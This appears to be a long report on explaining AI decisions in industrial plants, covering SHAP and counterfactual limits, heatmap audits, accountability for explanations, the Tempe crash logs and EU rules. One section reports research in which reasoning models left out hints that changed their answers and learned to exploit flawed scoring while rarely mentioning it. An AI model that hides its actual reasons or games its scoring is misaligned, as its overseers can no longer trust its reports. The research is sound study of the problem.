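In this example, a machine has high vibration and high temperature, and normal readings are the baseline. High vibration raises the black box's output by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.50 if it is added after high temperature, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.35. High temperature raises the output by 0.10 if added first and by 0.40 if added second, so its score is 0.25. The two scores add up to the full rise in output from 0.10 to 0.70.

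The additive model always adds 0.35 for high vibration and 0.25 for high temperature, so it gets the same SHAP scores as the black box. But if the engineer cools the machine, the risk falls to 0.30 in the black box and only to 0.45 in the additive model. If the plant stops any machine with a risk above 0.40, cooling is enough to avoid a stop only under the black box. The engineer can't tell from the SHAP scores whether cooling will be enough.

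SHAP's arithmetic is correct here. In the black box, vibration alone adds 0.20, temperature alone adds 0.10, and the two together add another 0.30 when both are high. SHAP splits that 0.30 equally between the two inputs, so its scores don't show that this part of the prediction depends on both. A separate score for the pair would show this, much as an EBM's heat map for two inputs does.

### Can engineers predict a model's behaviour from SHAP scores?

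*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. Its main theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

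Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the predicted risk. Whatever score temperature received, a flexible class of models contains one model with that score whose risk rises and another whose risk falls. If she answers from the score alone, then

worst-case chance of being right about a rising model + worst-case chance of being right about a falling model ≤ 1

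She could reach 1 by tossing a coin.

An input can have a positive SHAP score even when raising it would lower the output, though people often assume otherwise. In the invented pump model, the temperature curve peaks near 100°F. A bearing temperature of 105°F still counts in favour of a fault and gets a positive score, but the predicted risk would fall if the bearing got hotter.

The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models a network could represent, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed one input at a time, by up to 10% of its range, and tested whether the scores predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. LIME and methods based on the network's gradient (the slope of its output) sometimes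 did better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. For the overheated machine, one run with the temperature set to normal gives the answer. The method requires access to the model, and someone has to suspect the right input first. A list of scores can help identify that input, as it did in the chip factory, but someone must then test it.

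### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get different explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they often saw such disagreements. They also compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words.

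On photographs, agreement between methods depended on how finely they divided the image. LIME and SHAP both scored large patches, and about 95% of their top patches were the same. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels produced almost unrelated rankings, with a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they resolve such disagreements. In 86% of responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

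LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. For the bearing at 105°F, LIME would give temperature a negative weight because the curve slopes downward there, while SHAP would give it a positive score because the risk is above average. It would be a mistake to show either number on a screen labeled "importance of temperature" without stating what it measures.

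The same method can also give different results for models that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read heart traces, retrained the networks from different random starting points. They all performed well, but the average correlation between their heatmaps was only 0.52. The networks may have relied on different parts of the trace, in which case every heatmap could be faithful. If a plant retrains its controller daily, an explanation can therefore change overnight even when the equipment and the controller's accuracy stay the same.

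The heart study describes another limitation. When a heatmap highlights one wave in the trace, a doctor can't tell whether the wave's height, shape or timing affected the model's output. An engineer looking at a highlighted stretch of vibration data would have the same difficulty.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "the model would have rated this pump healthy if its bearing had been 6°F cooler." To find one, a program tries altered versions of the readings and keeps the one closest to the original that gets a different result. Some programs minimise the total size of the changes, while others change as few readings as possible.

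This avoids the problem in the worked example, because the program actually runs the model on the altered readings. If it does this correctly, the statement about the model is true. The statement may still be useless to the engineer, because many black boxes have small regions where they return "healthy" for combinations of readings that no healthy pump has ever had, and the nearest counterfactual may lie in one of them.

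*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls such counterfactuals unjustified. A justified counterfactual must be connected to a training record that the model classifies correctly. For the pump, this means we can gradually change the altered readings into those of a real healthy pump in the training data, with the model returning "healthy" at every step.

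Laugel and colleagues tested this on four datasets, mostly with random forests. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of the cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. They then ran three programs that search for counterfactuals on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the two real-world prediction tasks, house prices and reoffending, 84% to 100% of the counterfactuals the programs found were justified. On the two simplest datasets, the figure was as low as 63%.

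The safest solution is to show the engineer the most similar healthy pump in the training records, but a supplier may not provide access to those records. Laugel and colleagues note that some models, including logistic regression, have no unjustified counterfactuals by design.

An explanation can also be faithful to a model and still lead a technician to inspect the wrong machine. Suppose a pump shares a floor with a large press. A sensor on the pump picks up vibration from both machines, while a sensor on the floor picks up only the press. A good model subtracts the floor reading from the pump reading. The floor reading alone has no association with pump faults, but it gets a high importance score because the model uses it to remove the press's vibration. A technician who took that score as a diagnosis would inspect the press. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactual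 explanations among the methods that give importance to such inputs.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

One way to measure an explanation's faithfulness is to use it to predict the black-box model's output. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn each explanation into one curve per input. For a new case, they read each curve at the case's value for that input, add up the results, and compare the total with the model's output. They fit only a constant that sets the average level, so a good match has to come from the explanation.

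Selbæk and Hammer compared four methods. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets one input, such as temperature, to the same value in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small temperature changes among records that already have similar temperatures. This avoids unrealistic combinations, such as a stopped pump with a hot motor. SHAP and LIME produce scores for single cases, so they plotted these scores against the readings and averaged them within 20 ranges.

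The table shows how well the rebuilt predictions matched those of the black boxes on 13 real datasets. The measure is R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Explanation | R² |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 |
| ALE | 0.71 |
| PDP | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.54 |

When the researchers shuffled the heights within each curve, all four scores fell below zero, so the scores depend on the content of the explanations. LIME scored low partly because its curves were too flat, and stretching them to fit raised its score to 0.76.

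The ranking depends on how strongly the inputs are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up PDP curves gives the best possible summary of a model by separate curves when the inputs are independent. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on all five artificial datasets with independent inputs, but it beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where inputs were related. A pump's motor current, temperature and vibration tend to rise together, so SHAP is probably the better choice for most sensor records.

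The researchers also used the test to check other measures of explanation quality. They damaged explanations by a known amount and checked whether each measure rated the intact version better. Two of the five established measures nearly always did. A third, called infidelity, rated shuffled curves better than intact ones about two thirds of the time. The remaining two give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, and they usually rated the damaged version better. A supplier who quotes either of these two scores has therefore given no evidence that its explanations are faithful.

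### Does this favour black boxes with explanations?

Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models. On the classification datasets, they measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (its AUC). The black boxes averaged 0.917, an additive model fitted directly to the data reached 0.900, and predictions rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895. They take this to mean that someone who uses a black box with SHAP keeps the extra accuracy and learns nearly as much about the task as they would from the additive model.

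The additive model ranked 10.0% of pairs incorrectly, about a fifth more than the black boxes, which ranked 8.3% incorrectly. But this additive model used only a separate curve for each input. An EBM that also includes pairs of inputs might recover part of the difference, and on the TabArena datasets its classification error was only about 6% higher than LightGBM's.

The figure of 0.895 is weaker support for explanations than it seems, because it measures how well the SHAP curves would do if the plant used them to make decisions. The plant would act on the black box's outputs instead, and the curves reproduce about 80% of the variation in those outputs. The remaining variation includes the effects of input combinations that make the black box more accurate, which separate curves for each input can't explain. An additive model's curves describe it completely because they are the whole model.

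SHAP scores for a single case always add up to the exact difference between the model's output and the baseline. This is no evidence that the scores are right because, as Selbæk and Hammer point out, invented scores could have the same total.

An explanation with a high R² can also be inaccurate in the cases that matter. Suppose high vibration and high temperature each occur half the time, independently. The best pair of separate curves then reproduces 89% of the variation in the black box from the worked example. But for a machine with high vibration and normal temperature, the curves predict a risk of 0.375, while the black box returns 0.30. An engineer deciding whether to cool the machine needs an accurate figure for the risk at normal temperature.

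Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their measure doesn't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions. They show that SHAP summarises many models' general behaviour well. This helps an engineer looking for patterns much more than it helps someone disputing one decision.

### An audit of inspection heatmaps

Heatmaps present an extra danger because they look convincing when they land on a defect. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) audited them on maps of silicon wafers, which show where the failed chips are. The task was to sort the maps into eight defect patterns, such as a ring or a scratch, and a ninth class for wafers without one. They tested three ways of making a heatmap:

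- Grad-CAM takes the network's last internal maps of the image and gives each a weight according to how much it would raise the score of the chosen class. It then adds the maps and enlarges the result.
- Attention Rollout works on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. It multiplies the network's attention weights through all the layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the decision.
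- RISE hides random parts of the image 4,000 times. It averages the masks, giving the most weight to those that left the network confident.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap and averaged the network's confidence across the removals. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence drops sharply early on, so the average is low.

The table gives this average for one trained version of each network. "Own method" is Attention Rollout for ViT and Grad-CAM for the others.

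| Network | Own method, pixels blanked | Own method, pixels blurred | RISE, pixels blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Swin | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ViT | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

ResNet18 and DenseNet121 classified the wafers best, with a balanced accuracy of 90% compared with 80% for ViT, but their heatmaps were the least faithful when pixels were blanked. ResNet18's heatmaps highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect. An inspector who saw only one of them, on a wafer with a defect in the upper left, would have thought it excellent. The correlation between the heatmaps and the failed chips was 0.04 for ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.32 for ViT.

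The low RISE scores mean that a much more faithful heatmap was available for the same networks. However, RISE runs the network 4,000 times per image. At five milliseconds a run, that takes 20 seconds per wafer, which is acceptable in an audit but too slow for most conveyors.

The ranking reversed when the researchers blurred pixels instead of blanking them, and ResNet18 came out best. They argue that blanking suits wafer maps, where zero means background, and that blurring may leave enough of a small defect for the network to recognise. Still, a supplier could report either result, so a faithfulness score means little unless the removal method is reported with it.

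Jia and colleagues also ran a smaller test on MVTec AD, the inspection photographs used to test ConVAD. This time RISE did worse than Grad-CAM for all three networks that used Grad-CAM, scoring 0.71 to 0.94 against Grad-CAM's 0.41 to 0.67 (lower is better). No method was best on both datasets, so a plant has to repeat the audit on its own images.

In this second test, ViT's heatmaps overlapped most with the defects people had marked, but they had the worst faithfulness score of the four networks' own methods. A heatmap can therefore show an inspector where the defect is without showing what the network used. That may be enough for inspectors like those at Siemens, but it would mislead an engineer checking what the network responds to.

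### Can a language model explain itself?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an assistant that recommends closing a valve can also give a fluent explanation. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text. The explanation can influence the answer that follows, but it isn't guaranteed to include the factors that determined that answer.

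Engineers can test whether an assistant's stated reasoning is faithful by changing the input. Suppose a maintenance assistant diagnoses a worn bearing. The engineer adds a note from the shift supervisor, "probably fouling", and asks again. If the diagnosis changes to fouling but the reasoning discusses only motor current, the reasoning is unfaithful.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The team also trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a high score. The models learned to do this almost every time, but in most of the settings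 they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Both models are old, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Monitoring demands less than full explanation, because a monitor only has to spot signs of particular behaviour, such as an attempt to get round a restriction. A plant that reads an assistant's reasoning as a safeguard would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

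Unfaithful reasoning can still contain a good argument. If the assistant cites a pressure limit, the technician can look it up in the manual and close the valve for that reason, whatever led the model to suggest it. But if the assistant has already closed the valve and an investigator wants to know why, its stated reasoning is much weaker evidence. She would do better to start with the log of what the assistant read and the commands it sent, then rerun the model with parts of that input removed.

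## When is a post-hoc explanation good enough for accountability?

An investigator who has the logs and the model can rerun a decision and see what changes it. An injured worker usually has neither and must rely on the explanation the firm provides. Whether that explanation is good enough depends on what accountability means.

### Answering to someone

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an inspector, a professional body or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

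Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition also fits an industrial plant. If a robot crushes a fitter's hand, the firm may have to answer to a safety inspector, a court, its insurer and the works council. Each will want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

This definition requires more than transparency. A firm could publish an explanation of every decision its controller makes without being obliged to answer questions about them. The firm must also face possible consequences, which for Bovens distinguish being held to account from merely providing information. The forum needn't impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act.

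The forum must also identify the actor. In a plant, one company may have trained the controller and another connected it, while a manager set its targets and an operator was on shift. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, any member, or each person for their own contribution. He considers individual accountability the fairest for punishment, but it also requires the most detailed explanation. An engineer facing dismissal would want to know whether the fault was in the training data or a sensor, but a court can fine the firm without knowing this.

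### What must the explanation do?

When a firm's own engineers debug a model, they and their manager want the same thing. An explanation is good enough if it suggests a cause they can test, as SHAP did in the chip factory, because they lose only some time if it is wrong.

An operator who supervises a live system has to decide within seconds whether to overrule it, and may have to defend that decision later. She needs an explanation that helps her tell correct outputs from wrong ones, even if it doesn't describe how the model works. The heatmaps at Siemens may have helped mainly by showing workers where to look.

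An accident investigator has to establish what inputs the system received in one particular run, what it did, and which conditions determined the outcome.

A certifier decides whether a system may go into operation. Bovens treats accountability as looking back, but he notes that ministers may have to justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels. A supplier similarly has to justify in advance how its system will behave across all its operating conditions. An explanation of one decision covers very little of that behavior.

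An injured worker or a dissatisfied customer needs a true statement about the decision that is specific enough to dispute and that someone outside the firm can check. But the firm may lose money by providing one.

### When the firm chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examine this conflict of interest in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They accept that post-hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as in debugging or scientific research, but object to using them where interests are opposed. Their main example is a bank that has to explain why it refused someone a loan, and would prefer an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for complaint.

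They argue that people want explanations to decide whether to trust a system, to contest a decision or to do better next time, and that a false explanation is no use for any of these. We often trust people's explanations because we deal with the same people repeatedly, and someone who keeps giving false ones loses our trust. But a rejected applicant may deal with the bank only once and have no way to test the bank's explanation.

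According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated black box has no single true reason for a decision, and there is no mathematically unique way to say how much each input contributed. Many explanations of the same decision are therefore defensible, and the bank can pick the one that suits it without lying.

Whoever provides a post-hoc explanation can influence what it shows by choosing the method. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's result from a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. SHAP gave a large score to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest to capital gains. On a set of German credit records, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual. A bank could tell a rejected applicant either that a smaller loan would have been approved or that more savings would have been enough, and both statements could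 be true.

It can also choose the method's settings, such as how many altered copies LIME makes or how a counterfactual program measures the size of a change.

The model itself is a third choice. On a set of diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. A firm with two equally accurate models could keep the one with the more convenient explanations. It could also change how a model responds to unrealistic inputs. Many explanation methods rely on such inputs, which never occur in practice, so the explanations would change while the real decisions stayed the same.

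Finally, methods such as SHAP compare a case with reference records that someone has to select. In the earlier example, the black box gives a machine a 0.70 risk of failure when vibration and temperature are both high. Suppose the machine fails and its owner makes a warranty claim, with the supplier responsible for vibration and the owner for cooling. With normal machines as the reference, SHAP gives vibration a score of 0.35 and temperature 0.25. But the supplier could instead use other machines from the same series, which all vibrate heavily, run at a normal temperature and have a predicted risk of 0.30. Vibration then scores zero, because this machine vibrates as much as the others, and temperature scores 0.40. Both calculations are correct, and comparing a machine with others of its type sounds reasonable, but the second calculation makes the failure look like the owner's fault.

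Experiments by Bordt and colleagues show that a firm has these choices, at least on small public datasets. They don't measure how often firms exploit these choices or how often people are misled. Unlike someone making a single loan application, a works council may deal with the same management for decades, which gives management a reason to be honest. But this protects workers only from explanations they can later discover to be false. If management picks a convenient explanation from several defensible ones, workers may never find out.

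### What if the method is fixed, or the other side can rerun the model?

A contract could name the explanation method, its settings and the reference records before any dispute arises. The supplier in the warranty case could then no longer bring in a new set of reference machines after the failure. Accounting rules similarly let a company choose among several ways to spread the cost of a machine over its life, but don't let it switch between them every year to suit its results.

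This removes three of the firm's four choices, but the firm still chooses the model. It can train several, look at their explanations and install the one it prefers. Doing so is not much help in winning a particular dispute, since nobody knows in advance which decision someone will contest. It works better for hiding a general pattern, such as the influence of an input the firm would rather not discuss. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outside examiner could object, because it's hard to argue that a network that performs well on the firm's data was the wrong choice.

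A fixed method can also be consistently unhelpful. Even if a contract specifies SHAP in detail, the scores won't show whether cooling the machine would have brought its risk below the limit.

Rerunning the model is much more powerful. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner can check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model only if she can submit her own cases. Once she can do that, they argue, she should ignore the firm's explanation and test the model directly. For example, if she suspects a scheduling system treats older packers unfairly, she can enter the same work record with different ages.

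With access to the code and training data, an examiner could run further tests, including retraining the model. But there would still be no correct explanation to check the firm's against. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can establish by submitting cases, and warn that examining a system built by a large team may take more people than the examiner has.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are useless to someone who can query the model. That goes too far, because a list of influential inputs can help an examiner facing 50 sensors decide where to start. She can produce the list herself, using a method and reference records she chooses. They accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and say that what matters is who designs and runs them. So their argument counts against explanations that the firm controls, but it doesn't show that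 the methods are worthless to an examiner.

They also say that if society wants to leave the firm no discretion, it has to forbid black boxes and use interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this. A firm could presumably still choose among equally accurate rule lists and install one that replaces an embarrassing input with a correlated one. But the installed list makes the decisions, so the firm would have to falsify its records to show the injured worker a different list.

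### Does a real challenge need readable reasoning?

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that post-hoc explanations can't support a genuine challenge to a decision. To contest a decision, he says, people must be able to examine the reasoning behind it, find a specific point they disagree with, and base their challenge on that point. Someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing a separate program's approximation. In his view, that approximation has no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the decision.

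His alternative, the Glassbox Framework, is for public bodies that use language models. The language model reads the documents, but a Bayesian network produces the conclusion. The network is a diagram of named variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Experts specify the network before any case arrives.

In Leonelli's invented example, a language model processes an application for benefits and classifies the applicant as unemployed but her income as unclear. Because the network links employment to income, it flags a conflict and has the language model recheck the evidence of income. The network then calculates a 0.87 probability that she is eligible. If the probability had been low, she could have checked the variables and disputed, for example, the number of months of contributions on her record.

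Some post-hoc explanations have a formal relationship to the model. SHAP calculates its scores from the model's outputs, and a correctly computed counterfactual is a true statement about the model. But very different models can have the same SHAP scores.

People can also successfully challenge a decision without knowing all the reasoning behind it. Suppose a customer's camera system rejects a foundry's castings, and the foundry learns that the system would have accepted them if they had measured 0.2 mm wider. If the foundry shows that the customer's gauge reads 0.3 mm too low, it has good grounds for having the decision reversed. This counterfactual explanation is enough because it points to a fact that both sides can check.

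Leonelli's proposal would move some of the opacity into the language model that turns documents into values for the network, a step he calls unsolved. If the model regularly misses the evidence of someone's income, the network will reason correctly from wrong facts. He also warns that a badly specified network produces consistent but mistaken reasoning, which people may trust more because it looks auditable. He presents no experiment, so it's unknown whether applicants would contest decisions more successfully with his system.

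His stronger argument is about timing. If a firm has to write down its reasoning beforehand, and that reasoning produces the decision, a challenger knows what to dispute and the firm can't substitute different reasoning afterwards. An additive model or a rule list offers the same advantage for sensor records, without a language model.

### What the logs showed at Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

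Uber's system had recorded what it took the woman to be and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switched between vehicle and other | switched between both |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
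| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating someone who was walking steadily across the road as a new object.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when preventing the collision already required harder braking than its design allowed. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, relying on the operator to take over. When the second was up, the operator had not taken over, and the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision. The system was designed then only to sound an alert and slow down gradually, so it didn't brake hard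 to soften the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Other records showed what the operator had been doing. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the system's tablet. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Video showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak oversight of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. This is an example of the problem of many hands, and the logs were detailed enough for investigators to separate each party's contribution.

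Engineers also tested whether different software could have prevented the crash. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how the woman walked and found that its braking system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But the new software included many changes, so the test can't show which of them led to the earlier braking.

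None of these findings required a score for each input. Much of what mattered was in ordinary rules that engineers could read, such as the one-second delay. The system also worked in named steps and recorded the result of each. A single network that turned camera images directly into braking commands would have left no changing labels in the log.

Engineers can't tell from a list of labels why the classifier kept reclassifying the same woman. To investigate, they could rerun it on the recorded data with parts removed, such as the bicycle, and could use a post-hoc method to choose which parts to remove first.

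The investigation also depended on Uber's cooperation. According to the NTSB, Uber supplied the summary of the data and, at investigators' request, a playback of the sensor information. The group responsible for this part of the inquiry consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a Volvo director. The NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's motion with records from Volvo's control modules and found them consistent. Those modules didn't record how Uber's software had labelled the woman, so the NTSB couldn't use them to confirm the labels, which were the most important column in the log.

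Someone seeking compensation couldn't simply have relied on the result of the NTSB's investigation either, because the NTSB doesn't assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. In Bovens's terms, the NTSB could demand information from Uber and question it, but someone else had to impose consequences. Arizona's governor, for example, suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash.

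### A controller that vents gas

An invented case shows how different kinds of evidence would help someone making a claim. A chemical plant keeps a volatile liquid in a tank, where vapour builds up. Every ten seconds, a neural network chooses whether to run a compressor, which recovers the vapour but uses a lot of electricity, or open a vent. It gives each situation a score and opens the vent if the score is above 0.5.

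One afternoon, the vent opens while a contractor is working downwind, and the gas injures him. Pressure in the tank was high, and so was the price of electricity. The firm says that the controller was relieving the pressure. The contractor suspects that it was saving money. These are the network's scores, with all other inputs as they were at the time:

| Pressure | Electricity price | Score |
|---|---|---|
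| normal | normal | 0.05 |
| high | normal | 0.45 |
| normal | high | 0.15 |
| high | high | 0.75 |

The firm produces a SHAP chart with normal readings as the reference. The chart attributes 0.50 to pressure and 0.20 to price, so the firm can truthfully say that pressure contributed more than twice as much. But, as with the overheated machine, an additive model could have the same chart. In that model, high pressure would always add 0.50, so the score would be 0.55 at a normal price and the vent would open anyway. The contractor therefore can't tell from the chart whether he would have been injured if electricity had been cheap.

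His expert gets closer with a replay, running the saved network on the recorded readings but with the price set to normal. The score is 0.45 and the vent stays closed. This proves that this version of the controller would not have opened the vent at that moment if electricity had been at its normal price and everything else had been the same.

The firm could reply with its own replay, in which pressure is normal, the score is 0.15 and the vent also stays closed. Both results are true, because the decision depended on both conditions. If only the firm could run the network, it could report its own replay and leave out the other, so the contractor's expert needs to be able to choose which replays are run.

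She also has to choose realistic inputs. If the network takes in electricity demand as well as price, she should change both together. Lowering only the price creates a combination that may never occur, and the network's response to it may mean little.

Even a careful replay covers only one decision, and the pressure at that moment depended on earlier ones. If the controller had kept the compressor off since noon because electricity was expensive, the price was partly responsible for the pressure too, and the expert has to replay the whole afternoon. She needs a simulation of the tank to do that, because the recorded pressures resulted from what the controller actually did. The simulation would also show whether a safety valve would have released the gas ten minutes later anyway. Its results would depend on its assumptions, just as Volvo's results depended on assuming perfect sensors.

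Now suppose that the plant had used a readable controller instead:

1. If the pressure is above 9 bar, open the vent.
2. If the pressure is above 7 bar and electricity costs more than $150 per megawatt-hour, open the vent.
3. Otherwise, run the compressor.

If the log shows 7.8 bar and $210, anyone can see that the second rule opened the vent. The list of rules also proves that the controller would open it again whenever those conditions returned, and that whoever approved the controller could have known this. An inspector could have objected to the rule before anyone was hurt.

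To learn as much about the network, the expert would have to run it on many combinations of inputs. Trying 100 pressures with 100 prices takes 10,000 runs, which a computer can do quickly. With 50 inputs and only ten values for each, there are 10^50 combinations, so she can establish a pattern only in the region she chooses to test. She should also ask for the score that the designers used in training. If it penalized spending on electricity but not releasing gas, that would show how the controller could have learned to vent when prices were high, and who had set the priorities.

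The readable list also can't prove that it was the version running that afternoon, that the pressure gauge was accurate or that the gas caused the injury. Proving those requires logs, calibration records and medical evidence, whichever controller the plant uses.

### Which purposes can a post-hoc explanation serve?

A certifier should be especially wary of explanations of single decisions. On a set of breast cancer records, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to tell the SHAP scores of a classifier that was right 96% of the time from those of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. A supplier could therefore show her a few plausible charts from a model that had learned nothing. Summaries of many decisions can help her decide what to test, provided someone has measured how faithful they are. She should choose the measure before the supplier reports a result, because blanking pixels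 and blurring them gave opposite rankings in the audit of wafer heatmaps.

If staff use explanations to supervise an AI system as it runs, the plant has to test those explanations on its own staff, including with outputs that are wrong. Heatmaps helped workers at Siemens but did little for clinicians misled by a biased system.

In the table, "experiment" means researchers measured something directly relevant to the purpose, and "argument" means the conclusion rests on reasoning, even if examples support it.

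| Purpose | Does a post-hoc explanation suffice? | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging by the firm's engineers | Yes, as a source of ideas to test | Preserved model and data; a test of each suspected cause | Experiment in one chip factory, which tested the suspected machines but had no comparison group without explanations |
| Live supervision | Sometimes, if staff can check it quickly | A trial with the plant's own staff; measured faithfulness if they will treat it as the system's reason | Experiments, with mixed results |
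| Accident investigation | No, but it can suggest what to replay | Preserved model, inputs and actions; independent access to all of them | Argument, supported by the Tempe case; experiments show that feature scores predict a model's behaviour poorly |
| Certification | No, but summaries can guide testing | Preserved model and data; measured faithfulness; method fixed in advance; independent tests across operating conditions | Argument, supported by experiments on misleading SHAP scores and heatmaps |
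| Challenge by a worker or customer | Not if the firm alone chooses it; a counterfactual can suffice if the challenger's expert can check it | Preserved model and data; measured faithfulness for any feature scores; method fixed in advance; independent access to rerun the model | Argument; experiments show that firms can choose between explanations, not how often they do |

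## What do law and safety standards require?

The main European rules require records, information and human control, but none requires a plant to use an interpretable model. Most of these rules do not yet apply. European law is also starting to create duties to keep models and hand them over on demand. Without these, an injured worker's expert may be unable to rerun the model, because the firm may not have kept it or nobody may have the power to demand it.

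| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III, such as managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk products in Annex I, such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | by 2 August 2028 |

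The last three dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay is longer in practice for systems already on sale. If a supplier sells the first unit of a controller in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether nightly retraining by the controller itself counts as such a change.

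### Which industrial systems are high-risk?

The AI Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an industrial system can become high-risk in two ways.

Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, pressure equipment and gas appliances. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the system is still high-risk if the manufacturer follows official standards and checks the product itself, as the law sometimes allows.

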